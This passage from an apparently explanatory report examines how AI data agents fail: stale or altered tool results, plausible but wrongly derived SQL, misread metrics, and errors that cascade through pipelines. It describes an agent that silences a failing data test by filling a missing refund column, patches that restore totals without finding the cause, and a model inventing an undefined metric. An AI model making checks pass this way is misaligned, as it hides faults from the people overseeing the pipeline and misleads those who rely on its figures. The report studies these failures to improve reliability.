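| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple harness | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step harness | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Each number shows how many of ten scenarios were passed. Altogether, the agents passed 95 of 200 data-quality scenarios and 184 of 200 scenarios in which a tool timed out, returned an error, denied permission or changed its interface format.

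In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, along with the year. Llama and both Gemini agents still presented this figure as current, while the other two agents supplied about 1.43 billion for 2024. In the contradictory scenarios, two sources give different figures, as when a shop's orders table gives revenue of 350 and a finance report gives 300. An agent fails if it picks one figure and does not mention the other.

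Retrying helps with timeouts but not with stale data. With automatic retries, Llama passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, but its score on stale data fell from four to three. Its score on empty responses rose from one to seven when Mazumder and Lia combined all their remedies.

The researchers describe the weakness on data quality as a hypothesis, partly because they wrote those scenarios themselves. Most of the models they tested are also old now, and the tasks cover general knowledge, finance and programming rather than data warehouses. DeepSeek, the newest model, did much better than the rest on empty responses but no better on stale ones.

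*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports a similar result in a test closer to analysts' work. Agents answered 118 questions about small tables, and software altered some of the tool results before the agents received them. In one example, the tool correctly finds that Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the agent receives that amount with Store A's name. The source table is unchanged, so the agent can still look up the right answer. With three different harnesses and an OpenAI model, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. The drop understates the effect on agents that saw an altered result, because in 14–26% of runs the agent never received one.

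Checking again helped only when the data was good the second time. In a separate experiment with 24 tasks, the agents that started again got all 48 attempts right with clean data and all 48 wrong when the same corruption was still there. An agent that reruns its query on the shop's outdated revenue table would have the same problem, because the table would still be outdated. Tao and Yin introduced the errors artificially, and most of their tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so the experiment shows how readily agents accept a wrong result but not how often their tools return one.

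The agent may also see only part of a result, because harnesses shorten long tool outputs to save space. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured what this removed in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. The harness had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them, although even the longest prompt filled less than 6% of what the model could read. It cut the text after a fixed number of characters, so whatever came last was lost. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of cases and another in only 4.7%.

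In a controlled test, truncating results did not make the agent less accurate, but it led to 28% more tool calls. The agent named the right cause in all 15 runs with truncated results and in 14 of 15 with complete ones. The cause was conspicuous enough to show up outside the text that was cut. In a larger case, where the evidence was in only one place, the agent was right in none of five runs with truncated results and three of six with complete ones. There were too few runs to establish how much truncation reduces accuracy.

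Two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined cut tool outputs by position in a similar way, though the study did not test SQL. If a data agent lists revenue for 2,000 customers and then adds up the rows it can see, it may total only the first few dozen. It can avoid this by having the database calculate the total and return a single number.

### Right answers from wrong queries

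A faulty query can also return the right number. If every order in the shop contained exactly one item, joining the orders to the items would give the correct revenue. The first order with two items would make the figure wrong, even though nobody had changed the query.

Dutta and Moharir therefore propose judging the calculation as well as the answer, using a standard they call trace integrity. The trace must state the calculation explicitly, in runnable form, and use tables and columns that exist. The operations must match what the user asked for, and the reported answer must follow from them. Another person must be able to repeat the calculation on the same data and inspect how it works.

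One example is a question about which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent could use total instead of average revenue, include the trial accounts, or use the calendar quarter when the company has a different financial year. The query would still return a region, and with only a few regions, it might well be the right one by chance.

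To make such mistakes visible, the agent can write an execution contract, a short structured record of the calculation it intends to run. For this question, the contract lists the customer and revenue tables, the customer ID that joins them, and filters for active customers, non-trial accounts and the last quarter. It also specifies grouping by customer region and dividing revenue by the number of distinct customers. Software can then check that the columns exist and that the query excludes trial accounts. Someone in finance who cannot read SQL could still spot a wrong definition in the contract.

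Dutta and Moharir recommend that the agent normally write the contract before it sees any data values. Otherwise, the agent might choose whichever calculation gives a plausible result and justify it afterwards. They did not test this advice, and some tasks, such as looking for outliers, require seeing the values first.

They did measure the share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace, which they call the CAIT rate ("correct answer / invalid trace"). The 300 queries mentioned earlier came from prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 in three ways on each of 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev. The model wrote the query directly, after summarising the steps in ordinary language, or after writing an execution contract. A program then compared the operations in each query with those in the reference query.

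| Instruction | Correct answers | Of these, invalid trace | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summarise the steps first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Write a contract first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

If the measured rates are accurate, about half of the correct answers came from invalid calculations. But each rate is based on only 20 to 24 answers, and the intervals overlap so much that the lower rate for contracts could easily be due to chance.

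The bigger problem is that the program compares structure, so it can reject a query that is written differently from the reference query but always gives the same result. It also treats the reference query as correct, although Jin, Zhu and colleagues found errors in more than half of the BIRD Mini-Dev examples. Dutta and Moharir say the rate includes cases their program could not verify, and warn against reading it as the share of queries that are actually wrong.

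Their own counts also suggest that passing the check is a weak sign that an answer is right. Across the three conditions, 31 of the 122 queries that passed (25%) gave the correct answer, compared with 35 of the 127 that ran but failed the check (28%). This may be because the program looks for missing filters, joins and groupings, but a query can include all the necessary ones and still search for the wrong value.

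Klopfenstein and colleagues offer a better test of how often a query that returns the right answer is still wrong. Their software takes a query that has passed BIRD's official test and searches for a small invented database on which it and the reference query give different results. The highest-scoring of the ten systems they tested passed the official test on 71% of 1,533 questions. The software found such a database for 207 of that system's passing queries, or about 19%.

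In a manual check of 50 of the differences, the AI-written query was mainly at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference query was wrong. If the same proportions hold for all 207 differences, roughly 54 of the system's queries passed by luck, about 5% of those that passed. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and the software could not analyse every query and tried only databases with up to five rows per table. The system was also much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 with a simple prompt. Still, the true share for a good system is probably closer to 5% than to 50%.

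A flawed query that happens to return the right answer does no harm if someone runs it only once, but a nightly pipeline keeps running it on new data, and eventually the answer will be wrong.

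## Do agents know what a company means by its own figures?

A query can have the right joins and filters and still calculate a different figure from the one the company means. The shop's manager may get a revenue of 350 while the finance department, which subtracts refunds, reports 300.

An agent can make this kind of mistake about the metric, as here, or about the table, the period or the population. It may read the raw orders when finance reports from a cleaned copy. It may take "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter when the company's financial year starts in April. It may count people who only opened a free account as customers. The schema rarely shows which reading is correct. In the AvalancheBench benchmark, misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of the points agents lost.

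Company definitions are often more involved than the shop's. For *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) built a test database modelled on car dealerships. Its definition of "service revenue" includes only closed repair orders from retail customers, only posted lines, and only dealers that are still active. Claude Opus 4.8, given just the schema, added up what customers had paid for labour and parts and applied none of these conditions, as a skilled analyst new to the company probably would have done.

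### Choices that the question leaves open

Sometimes a question has two reasonable readings. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of the average rental price per day for two films. One costs $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices, $3 and $1, is $2. But the average price of $6 divided by the average duration of four days is $1.50.

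People also make such choices without saying so. An influential economics study reported that high public debt slows growth, but its averages gave a country with one high-debt year as much weight as a country with many. When critics corrected the data and weighted each year equally, growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

One question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts rows and returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues found 156 questions in BIRD's development set, about one in ten, whose answer changes under another reading. Two of the researchers judged both readings valid on 79 questions. Accepting either reading on those questions raised the average accuracy of four models from 25% to 57%.

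To test whether models report such choices, the team wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests each specified a different reading, and the third left the choice open. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and give SQL for any other reading. In sets where a model could compute both readings when asked for each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both for the open request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all sets, the models mentioned that there was a choice only 38–70% of the time.

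The models did especially badly on ties. None returned both readings in more than one of the 22 sets about ties, so a manager who asks for the biggest order may never learn that two orders share first place. These rates show that the models usually could have calculated the other answer but did not offer it. Because the researchers built every open request to be ambiguous, the rates do not measure how often ordinary questions are ambiguous.

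### The Thumbtack study

Most benchmarks use public data, so there is no finance department to dispute an agent's figures. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an internal data agent at their company, Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring local professionals.

The team chose 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas, and ran each one three times with each of two model configurations, producing 300 traces. The study calls the configurations Fast and Reasoning but does not identify the models. The questions ran in random order, each in a separate session, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

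Only the ten finance questions had complete expert answers. An expert in the area wrote each answer, and a second analyst approved it. An answer could specify which tables to use and avoid, the dates and filters, the steps of the analysis, an acceptable range for the result, and claims the agent must not make. Each answer took a few hours to write and review.

Scoring began with a check that the run was valid, because a failed login to the warehouse does not reflect the agent's judgement. Each remaining check got a yes (1 point), a partial (0.5), a no (0) or an unknown. Unknowns did not count towards the average, and the team reported the share of decided cases separately. One yes, one partial, one no and one unknown would give a score of 50% with 75% coverage.

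| Measure | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an early refusal | 73% | 0% |
| Runs that answered with real data | 21% | 73% |
| Runs that hit the limit on tool use | 0% | 16% |
| Average time per run | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Finance: used the required table | 0% | 50% |
| Finance: broke the figure down as expected | 3% | 10% |
| Questions where the tables or interpretation changed between runs | 21 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

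The Reasoning configuration attempted all 50 questions, but on 41 it used different tables or interpreted the question differently from one run to the next. The values changed on another eight, and only one question was stable across all three runs. Fast looks steadier partly because it often gave no answer.

Some of the changes may have been harmless, since two tables can hold the same data. But the 40 questions outside finance had no complete expert answer to show which interpretation was right. Three repetitions can also miss some instability, so Kolli and colleagues treat the 41 as a minimum.

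One finance question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In one Reasoning run, the headline figures were within about 0.3% of the expert's. But the agent had not used the company's source of truth or split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. That split matters because revenue can grow when customers book more projects or when each project brings in more, and a company might respond differently to each.

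This was typical. Of the 30 Reasoning traces on finance questions, 15 used a non-canonical table (one other than the company's agreed source), and 27 skipped the expected breakdown. All 30 ended in a complete, plausible answer. A manager who wanted only the headline number might not mind a 0.3% difference, but the gap between the two tables may be larger next quarter.

The study sorts failures by the stage of the work at which they occur. The shop can supply an example of each:

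| Stage | What goes wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | Wrong metric, scope or group | Reports 350 when the manager wants revenue after refunds |
| Choosing a source | Wrong table or definition | Reads raw orders instead of finance's table |
| Running SQL and tools | Wrong period, grain, join or filter | Counts the third order three times |
| Analytical method | Missing breakdown | Reports a rise without separating the number of orders from their size |
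| Drawing conclusions | Unsupported causal claim | Credits an advert without checking other causes |
| Grounding | Implausible answer, or one that contradicts the query result | Gets 300 from the query and writes 350 |
| Repeatability | Different tables, values or conclusions between runs | Reports 350 on Monday and 300 on Tuesday from the same data |

These results come from one agent at one company, and the team did not measure how well its experts agreed with each other. Fast also failed the study's own validity check, which under the study's rules makes its quality scores untrustworthy. The results for Reasoning are therefore more informative on their own than as evidence of an improvement over Fast.

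### How definitions and questions are meant to help

Kolli and colleagues recommend giving agents metric definitions and a ranking of sources, but they did not test either. The simplest way to provide this information is to document what each column means and which table to use for which purpose, and have the agent read the documentation before writing SQL. The agent can still misapply it.

A semantic layer can be stricter. In the shop, finance might define net revenue once, as order amounts minus refunds, and list the ways to split it, such as by month. When the manager asks a question, the agent chooses only "net revenue" and "month", and software generates the SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) of dbt Labs, which sells such a layer, explain in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* that the agent then cannot write a faulty join. The agent can still choose gross revenue when the manager means net,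 in which case the layer will correctly calculate the wrong metric.

The term "semantic layer" is confusing because many people also use it for a plain text document. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes a "runtime form", in which software enforces the definitions, from a "context form", in which the model only reads them. Several of the experiments below tested only the context form.

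An agent can also ask what the user means. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if the people who set it up have told it to. Asking works only when the agent notices the ambiguity. A vague question such as "What do you mean by revenue?" also leaves the definition to a manager who may not know that there are two versions. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that instead runs the query under each interpretation and bases its question on the differences in the results.

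Xu and colleagues skip the question. Their method lists the possible readings and calculates each one separately, so the manager would see "350, or 300 after refunds". The share of open requests for which it returned every reading was 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer in their own tests, and 29 points higher in an existing benchmark of ambiguous questions, with no significant loss of precision on clear requests. It also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. However, the simulated user always recognised the intended reading, which real managers may not, and the team imitated the commercial products from their documentation instead of running them.

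After the user has chosen, many systems rewrite the whole request, which can drop a formula or a column. Adding the choice as one sentence to the unchanged request produced a correct query 80.7% of the time, 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more often than rewriting.

### Tests by researchers

The most independent comparison found that a semantic layer had small effects on accuracy. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from two universities and Oracle, tested seven models on 1,514 tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote the semantic layer, which described each column's contents and units and how the tables join, but did not include a company's agreed metrics. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which sometimes gave up on solvable tasks, and by 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which often answered without looking at the data. Accuracy for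 the three strongest models was effectively unchanged, falling by 0.4 points.

That average doesn't show that strong agents sometimes stopped checking the data when they had the description. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them without the description, and started using them in only 11. The strongest models' accuracy fell from 68% to 31% on the runs where they stopped checking. Among 100 answers that went from right to wrong, the agent had stopped checking in 25, and the description had misled it in only 2. Sourati and colleagues give the example of a description that correctly lists a price column in a sales table. The agent uses that column without opening the table, so it misses a second column of discounted prices.

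The gains are much larger when the definitions contain a rule that the agent could not have guessed. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, independent researcher Ye (2026) tested an open-source library on DABStep, a card-payments benchmark. In DABStep's fee table, a missing value means that the fee applies to every case, not that the value is unknown. An agent that treats missing values in the usual way gets a total that looks right but is wrong.

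Ye compared four set-ups, giving the agent one of the following: only the schema, the schema with the benchmark's manual pasted into the prompt, a set of lookup tools with all the definitions blanked out, or the same tools with the definitions restored. The table shows accuracy on the hard tasks.

| Model | Schema only | Manual in the prompt | Tools, no definitions | Tools and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
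| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

Restoring the definitions added 26 to 36 points, far more than the empty tools did. How the agent received the definitions also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same with the full manual as with no documentation, and its queries rarely applied all the necessary fee rules. Ye suggests that a rule is easier to apply when the agent can look it up separately than when it is buried in a long prompt, although the prompt's length alone might also have hurt performance.

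Ye had to reconstruct most of the answer key, but the benchmark's official grading of one model confirmed the large gap. The model scored 51.9% with tools and definitions and 18.8% with the manual. However, the definitions describe fees, which are the subject of 294 of the 332 hard tasks. On the other 38, Ye found no detectable advantage over the manual.

Pillai, who works at the car-industry company Cox Automotive, tested a framework he had designed. On invented dealership data, Claude Opus 4.8 got none of the answers right with only the schema, 50% with metric definitions, and 95% with the full framework, which also checks each query and sends faulty ones back. With only the schema, a score of zero was almost certain, because an answer counted as right only if it applied conditions the model had never seen. On real American vehicle-safety data, the scores for the same three setups were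 65%, 68% and 100%. With definitions alone, the model stopped leaving out filters, but its accuracy barely improved, probably because a third of its queries still ignored limits on which manufacturer's data the user could see.

### Tests by vendors

Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the semantic-layer company Cube, used 99 questions about a sample retail database to test a text document of about 9,000 characters. The document explained, for instance, that "sales" means online sales by default and that a daily stock count must not be added up across days. Without the stock rule, models often overstated stock about a thousandfold.

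| Model | Schema only | With the document | Questions fixed | Questions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gain is too large and consistent to be chance, but its size depends on the questions, and the team deliberately included some that require knowing conventions like these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the answers, including its own. Even with the document, almost a third of the answers were wrong.

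Ganz and Perigaud tested a layer that generates the queries. They ran 11 questions about an insurance database 20 times each. On the original tables, the layer answered eight questions correctly every time and could not answer the other three. The team then had an AI model design three additional tables so that the layer could cover all 11. After that, the layer scored 98.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. When the same models wrote their own SQL, they scored 90.0% and 84.1% on the improved tables, up from 64.5% each on the original ones. For both models, the gain from better-organised tables was larger than the layer's remaining lead.

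Eleven questions are very few, especially when the new tables were designed to answer them. Bodo, a competing vendor, has since claimed a perfect score on the same questions without a hand-built layer. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220, so the test can no longer distinguish between good products.

### What a semantic layer cannot do

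A semantic layer covers only the questions that someone has defined. Ye turned the fee definitions into ready-made queries, which gave the right answer to all 176 tasks they covered, but these were only 53% of the hard tasks. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes similar gaps, where the agent failed because the layer lacked a column or a link between two tables. The remedy was to extend the layer rather than change the agent.

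If a question asks for a metric that the layer does not define, the result depends on the layer's form. A layer that generates the queries returns an error, which is inconvenient but safe. An agent that only reads the definitions can make up its own. Pillai wrote 40 awkward questions, 16 of which asked for plausible metrics that did not exist in the layer, such as a "complaint severity index". Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to refuse undefined metrics, but in all three runs it invented a formula for "year-over-year change". The framework's automatic checks caught missing filters every time, because software can test for a required filter, but the model still had to recognise when a metric had no definition.

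Even a well-defined metric leaves some choices open. Xu and colleagues point out that a layer usually defines the formula and what to count, but not whether a list of the top ten customers should include an eleventh who is tied for tenth.

A layer's definitions also have to be kept up to date. Suppose the shop's finance department decides in January to count delivery charges as revenue, and nobody updates the definition. Every dashboard and agent will then report the same outdated figure. Without a layer, two conflicting answers might have made someone suspicious. An agent that trusts the definition and no longer looks at the data, like those in the study by Sourati and colleagues, is also unlikely to notice the error.

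The experiments described here do not measure this risk because they used definitions written for data that did not change. For example, Cube's document sets the "current" date to 31 December 2009, when the sample data ends. That line helped the models answer questions about the last quarter, but in a live data warehouse it would have been wrong the next day.

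## How does one mistake spread through a pipeline?

A wrong figure in a shared table gets into every other table, report and forecast that reads from it, even if their own code is correct. It can therefore spread further than a wrong figure in a chat reply, which misleads the person who asked for it.

Suppose the small shop's true revenue is 300 a day after refunds. One night the payment provider sends a file with an empty refund column. After each run, the pipeline tests the data with a query that checks whether every order has a refund status. The test fails and the job stops. A data agent that maintains the pipeline fills the column with "no". The test now passes and the job finishes, but the daily revenue table shows 350 because the pipeline no longer subtracts refunds.

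The provider keeps sending the same faulty file, and nobody notices for five days. By then the dashboard total for those days is 250 too high. The shop's forecast is the average of the past ten days, five of which are now wrong, so it predicts 325 a day. An automated job then orders enough stock for 30 days of sales at that rate.

| Where the error ends up | Correct | With the error | How to correct it |
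|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue table | 300 a day | 350 a day | Recalculate five rows |
| Dashboard, five-day total | 1,500 | 1,750 | Refresh it after correcting the table |
| Forecast | 300 a day | 325 a day | Run it again after correcting the table |
| Stock order, 30 days | 9,000 | 9,750 | Ask the supplier to change the order |

On the sixth day someone finds the fault and repairs the code. New rows are correct from then on, but the five old rows still contain 350. Five days later the forecast is still 325, because its ten-day average includes those five rows.

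The shop therefore has to rebuild the revenue table and then everything that depends on it, in the right order. If it runs the forecast first, the forecast reads the wrong rows again. Lineage records list the dependent tables and their order, but they usually leave out copies such as a spreadsheet that a manager exported on the third day.

A query can't undo the stock order, so someone has to call the supplier, who may already have shipped the goods. Someone also has to realise that the order was based on the wrong forecast, which is difficult if the rebuild has overwritten that forecast. Keeping the old forecast, with a record of which decisions used it, lets people work out what else to reverse.

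### Changed columns, repeated loads and faulty rebuilds

An agent can introduce an error like this while making a requested change. Suppose a manager wants one report to show sales without tax, and the agent changes the shared amount column to exclude tax. The column's name and type stay the same, so other queries that use it still run, and a bonus scheme based on sales including tax now pays too little. If the agent had renamed the column, those queries would have failed with an error message.

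To make such a change safely, the agent has to find everything that uses the column. DAComp, the benchmark by Lei and colleagues, includes 50 tasks in which an agent adapts an existing pipeline to a new requirement. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, left out about 12% of the SQL files that these changes required, compared with 5% when it built pipelines from scratch. Its error rate for dependencies between tables was 56%. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because a query can sometimes get the same column from either of two tables.

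Running a job twice can also corrupt data. Suppose a nightly job adds each day's orders to the orders table, and the connection drops after the database saves the rows but before it confirms the save. The agent gets a timeout error and runs the job again, so every order from that day appears twice and the day's reported revenue doubles. Retrying makes sense for a query that only reads data, but an agent may also retry a job that writes data. Some of the early agents tested on ELT-Bench loaded the same data more than once.

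The usual protection is to make the job idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For the daily revenue table, the job can delete the day's row before writing it again:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM daily_revenue WHERE day = '2026-10-05';
INSERT INTO daily_revenue (day, revenue)
SELECT '2026-10-05', SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE ordered_on = '2026-10-05' AND refunded = 'no';
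COMMIT;
```

The first and last lines make the database save both changes or neither. Every job in the chain needs this kind of protection, because if the orders table already contains each order twice, this query will calculate the same doubled revenue every time.

Rebuilding past data, which data engineers call a backfill, is the way to correct the shop's five wrong rows, but it can also damage correct rows because it uses the data as it is today. If the customer table stores only current addresses, the rebuild assigns all past orders from a customer who has moved from Berlin to Munich to Munich, which changes last year's sales by city. If the shop deletes raw orders after 90 days, an agent that rebuilds the whole year may erase nine months of correct figures.

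Rebuilds can also disagree with the original figures for a legitimate reason. Many nightly jobs save time by processing only new rows. If such a job selects orders by order date, it misses a refund recorded three days later, whereas a full rebuild includes it. The rebuilt figure is closer to the truth, but it doesn't match the one finance has published. The agent can't determine from the data which figure the company wants to keep.

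### The arithmetic of twelve steps

Suppose a table depends on twelve steps, and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.97¹², or about 69%.

If a check after each step catches four in five errors, and someone corrects every error it catches, each step is wrong 0.6% of the time instead of 3%. The chance that all twelve steps are right then rises to 0.994 to the twelfth power, or about 93%.

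In practice errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands refunds in one step will probably misunderstand them in the next. With a 3% error rate per step, the share of pipelines with no errors must lie between 64% and 97%. It is 64% if no pipeline has more than one wrong step, and 97% if the same 3% of pipelines are wrong at every step. The 69% for independent errors is therefore near the pessimistic end. Clustered errors affect fewer pipelines, but they are harder to notice because the wrong tables are consistent with each other.

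It is too optimistic to assume that the checks are independent of the steps, because if the same model writes both a step and its check, a misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose a third of errors are of this kind and always get past the check, while the check still catches four in five of the rest. Then 1.4% of steps remain wrong, and the chance that all twelve are right is 84% instead of 93%.

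### How far errors spread in tests

Lei and colleagues measured how much of an agent's work is lost to errors in earlier tables. They calculated two scores for 30 pipelines that agents built from scratch. For the component score, they tested the code for each table using correct inputs. For the cascading failure score, they ran the pipeline as the agent built it and gave a table no credit if any table it depended on was wrong.

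Suppose the shop has five tables. The cleaned orders table feeds the daily revenue table, which feeds a dashboard table and a forecast table. The customers table is separate. If only the code for daily revenue is wrong, the component score gives credit for four of the five tables, while the cascading failure score gives credit only for cleaned orders and customers.

GPT-5 scored 62 out of 100 on the first measure and 31 on the second. The next four models also lost at least half their score. The second measure is deliberately strict. A table can get no credit even if its own values are right, for example because it doesn't use the faulty column, so the measure somewhat overstates how far wrong figures spread.

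Most of the errors in the final tables were inherited from earlier tables. GPT-5's calculation error rate in the final tables was 44%, with 40 percentage points inherited and 4 from the table's own code. When the task was to change an existing pipeline, 20 points were inherited and 13 came from the table's own code, presumably because more of the earlier tables were already correct. The models tested are now old and the data was synthetic, so current agents may do considerably better.

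In one of the benchmark's examples, the original mistake is a single extra row. A table of advertising accounts should have one current row per account, but one account has two. A later query joins the accounts to their spending and counts that account's 10,000 twice. The company's total spending comes out as 35,000 instead of 25,000, and the average per account as 17,500 instead of 12,500. Someone who checked only the query that calculates the average would find nothing wrong with it.

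Errors can spread in the same way within a single analysis. In another DAComp task, an agent had to select job records by education requirement, using both the education column and the free-text job descriptions. It filtered on the column but never searched the descriptions. All its later calculations used this incomplete sample, so its conclusions would have been unreliable even if the rest of its method had been faultless.

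In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread between the answers in a report. They wrote 58 questions about three invented companies and gave agents all the questions about a company at once, so the agents had to decide which results to reuse. For four combinations of model and harness, they then traced all 252 answers that scored less than full marks to the source of the error.

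| Origin of the failure | Share of failures | Share of lost points |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own error, which caused no other failure | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| The answer's own error, which caused other failures (a root error) | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| An earlier result that the answer had to build on | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| An earlier result that the answer should not have used | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Root errors and the failures they caused account for 42.2% of the lost points. On average, each root error caused about two other answers to fail. In one run, an agent had to group a travel agency's advertising images by what they showed. It looked at a single image, wrote a fixed list of twelve generic labels, and missed at least two of the six real groups. Four later answers about audiences, budgets and advertising strategy failed because they depended on the grouping.

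Not every answer that depends on a root error fails. In the travel and customer-support tasks, the share that failed ranged from 29% to 64%, depending on the task and the agent. In several runs, the agent listed four customer problems as undocumented when only two were. A later question asked only for workarounds for the two that really were undocumented, so the answers to it still got full marks.

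These findings suggest checking shared results first. In the travel task, Snowflake's CoCo harness lost 30% of the available points and OpenAI's Codex lost 41%, both running GPT-5.6 Sol. CoCo made more isolated errors than Codex but no root errors. The 42.2% figure would differ in another report, though, because it depends on how many questions share results. Three AI judges graded the answers, and all three agreed on only 67% of them. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, whose products were part of the test.

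### Can agents find where an error started?

Before a company can rebuild the right tables, someone has to find the source of the error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested whether agents can find it. It planted one fault in a working pipeline, such as a wrong join or missing values in the source data, and showed the agent only a symptom.

In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test has failed. The cause is three tables upstream, where a shifted date makes the pipeline use the previous day's exchange rates. An agent could trace the figure back through the revenue and payment tables to the exchange rates. It could also look at just the dashboard figure and a log, and correctly guess that exchange rates are the cause.

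To separate the two, the benchmark records which tables, logs and other objects the agent opened. A correct diagnosis counts as supported if the agent inspected at least half of the objects on a predefined path of evidence. Each model had two attempts at each of 64 tasks.

| Model | Found the cause | Found it with supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% |
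| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% |

On average, the models found the cause 48% of the time, and 18% of their correct diagnoses lacked support. All 75 unsupported diagnoses were for faults that had caused an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. An error message often names the faulty column, so the agent may not need to look much further. The benchmark also accepts only one path of evidence, so a sound investigation that follows another path can count as a guess. The unsupported diagnoses probably matter less than the 52% of runs in which the agent did not find the cause.

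Agents often recognise the kind of fault but blame the wrong table. In a separate analysis of faults where values were missing from the source data, agents named the right kind of fault 93% of the time but the right object only 6% of the time. Faults are also harder to find when they are further from the symptom. In a pilot study, GPT-5 found 88% of faults one step upstream of the symptom and 67% of those three steps upstream. An agent that repairs the wrong table leaves the source of the error in place and may damage a table that was correct.

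A real investigation would be harder in some ways, because the prompt told agents that the pipeline contained a fault and listed the possible types. A company may not know whether a surprising figure is an error. The mix of planted faults also does not reflect how often each type occurs in practice.

Better instructions can help. In one test project, GPT-5 mini never opened the available reports of problems from users. When the prompt mentioned these reports and required the agent to trace the problem upstream, the model read them in every run and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. The weaker GPT-4o mini improved only from 0% to 14%.

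### Repairs that hide the cause

An agent can make a pipeline look healthy without finding out what was wrong, as the shop's agent did when it filled in the refund column. Kwok and colleagues tested how easily this can happen, using simple patches that removed duplicates or replaced missing values without a language model or any attempt to find the fault. On 53 faults that changed the output's row counts or totals, the best patches restored the expected figures in 51% of cases, which would have satisfied a check that compares only the final figures, but they identified the faulty object in only 6%.

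Agents also make repairs that work without a correct diagnosis. On one set of ten cases, GPT-5 restored the expected output in 58% of runs but identified the cause in only 43%, so in at least 15% of runs it repaired the output without identifying the cause. In another pilot, it found the cause in 82% of runs and repaired the output in 63%. A repair made without finding the cause may work on today's data and fail on the next file, and by then the alert that might have led someone to the cause is gone.

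Removing or weakening a test is another way to silence it. Kwok and colleagues planted such a fault in three projects by dropping the test for duplicate order numbers and letting one duplicate through. The pipeline ran without an error, but a join spread the duplicate into later totals. In all 30 runs, GPT-4o mini looked up the rule that order numbers must be unique and found that it was not enforced and that one row violated it. It never identified this as the cause, and instead named the tables with the wrong totals. The newer GPT-5 mini identified the cause in between 10% and 50% of runs, depending on the project.

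The shop's agent should have left the job stopped and told someone that the refund column was empty. The dashboard would have been out of date until the payment provider sent a corrected file, but the shop would not have ordered too much stock.

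## What goes wrong when agents build models and run statistical analyses?

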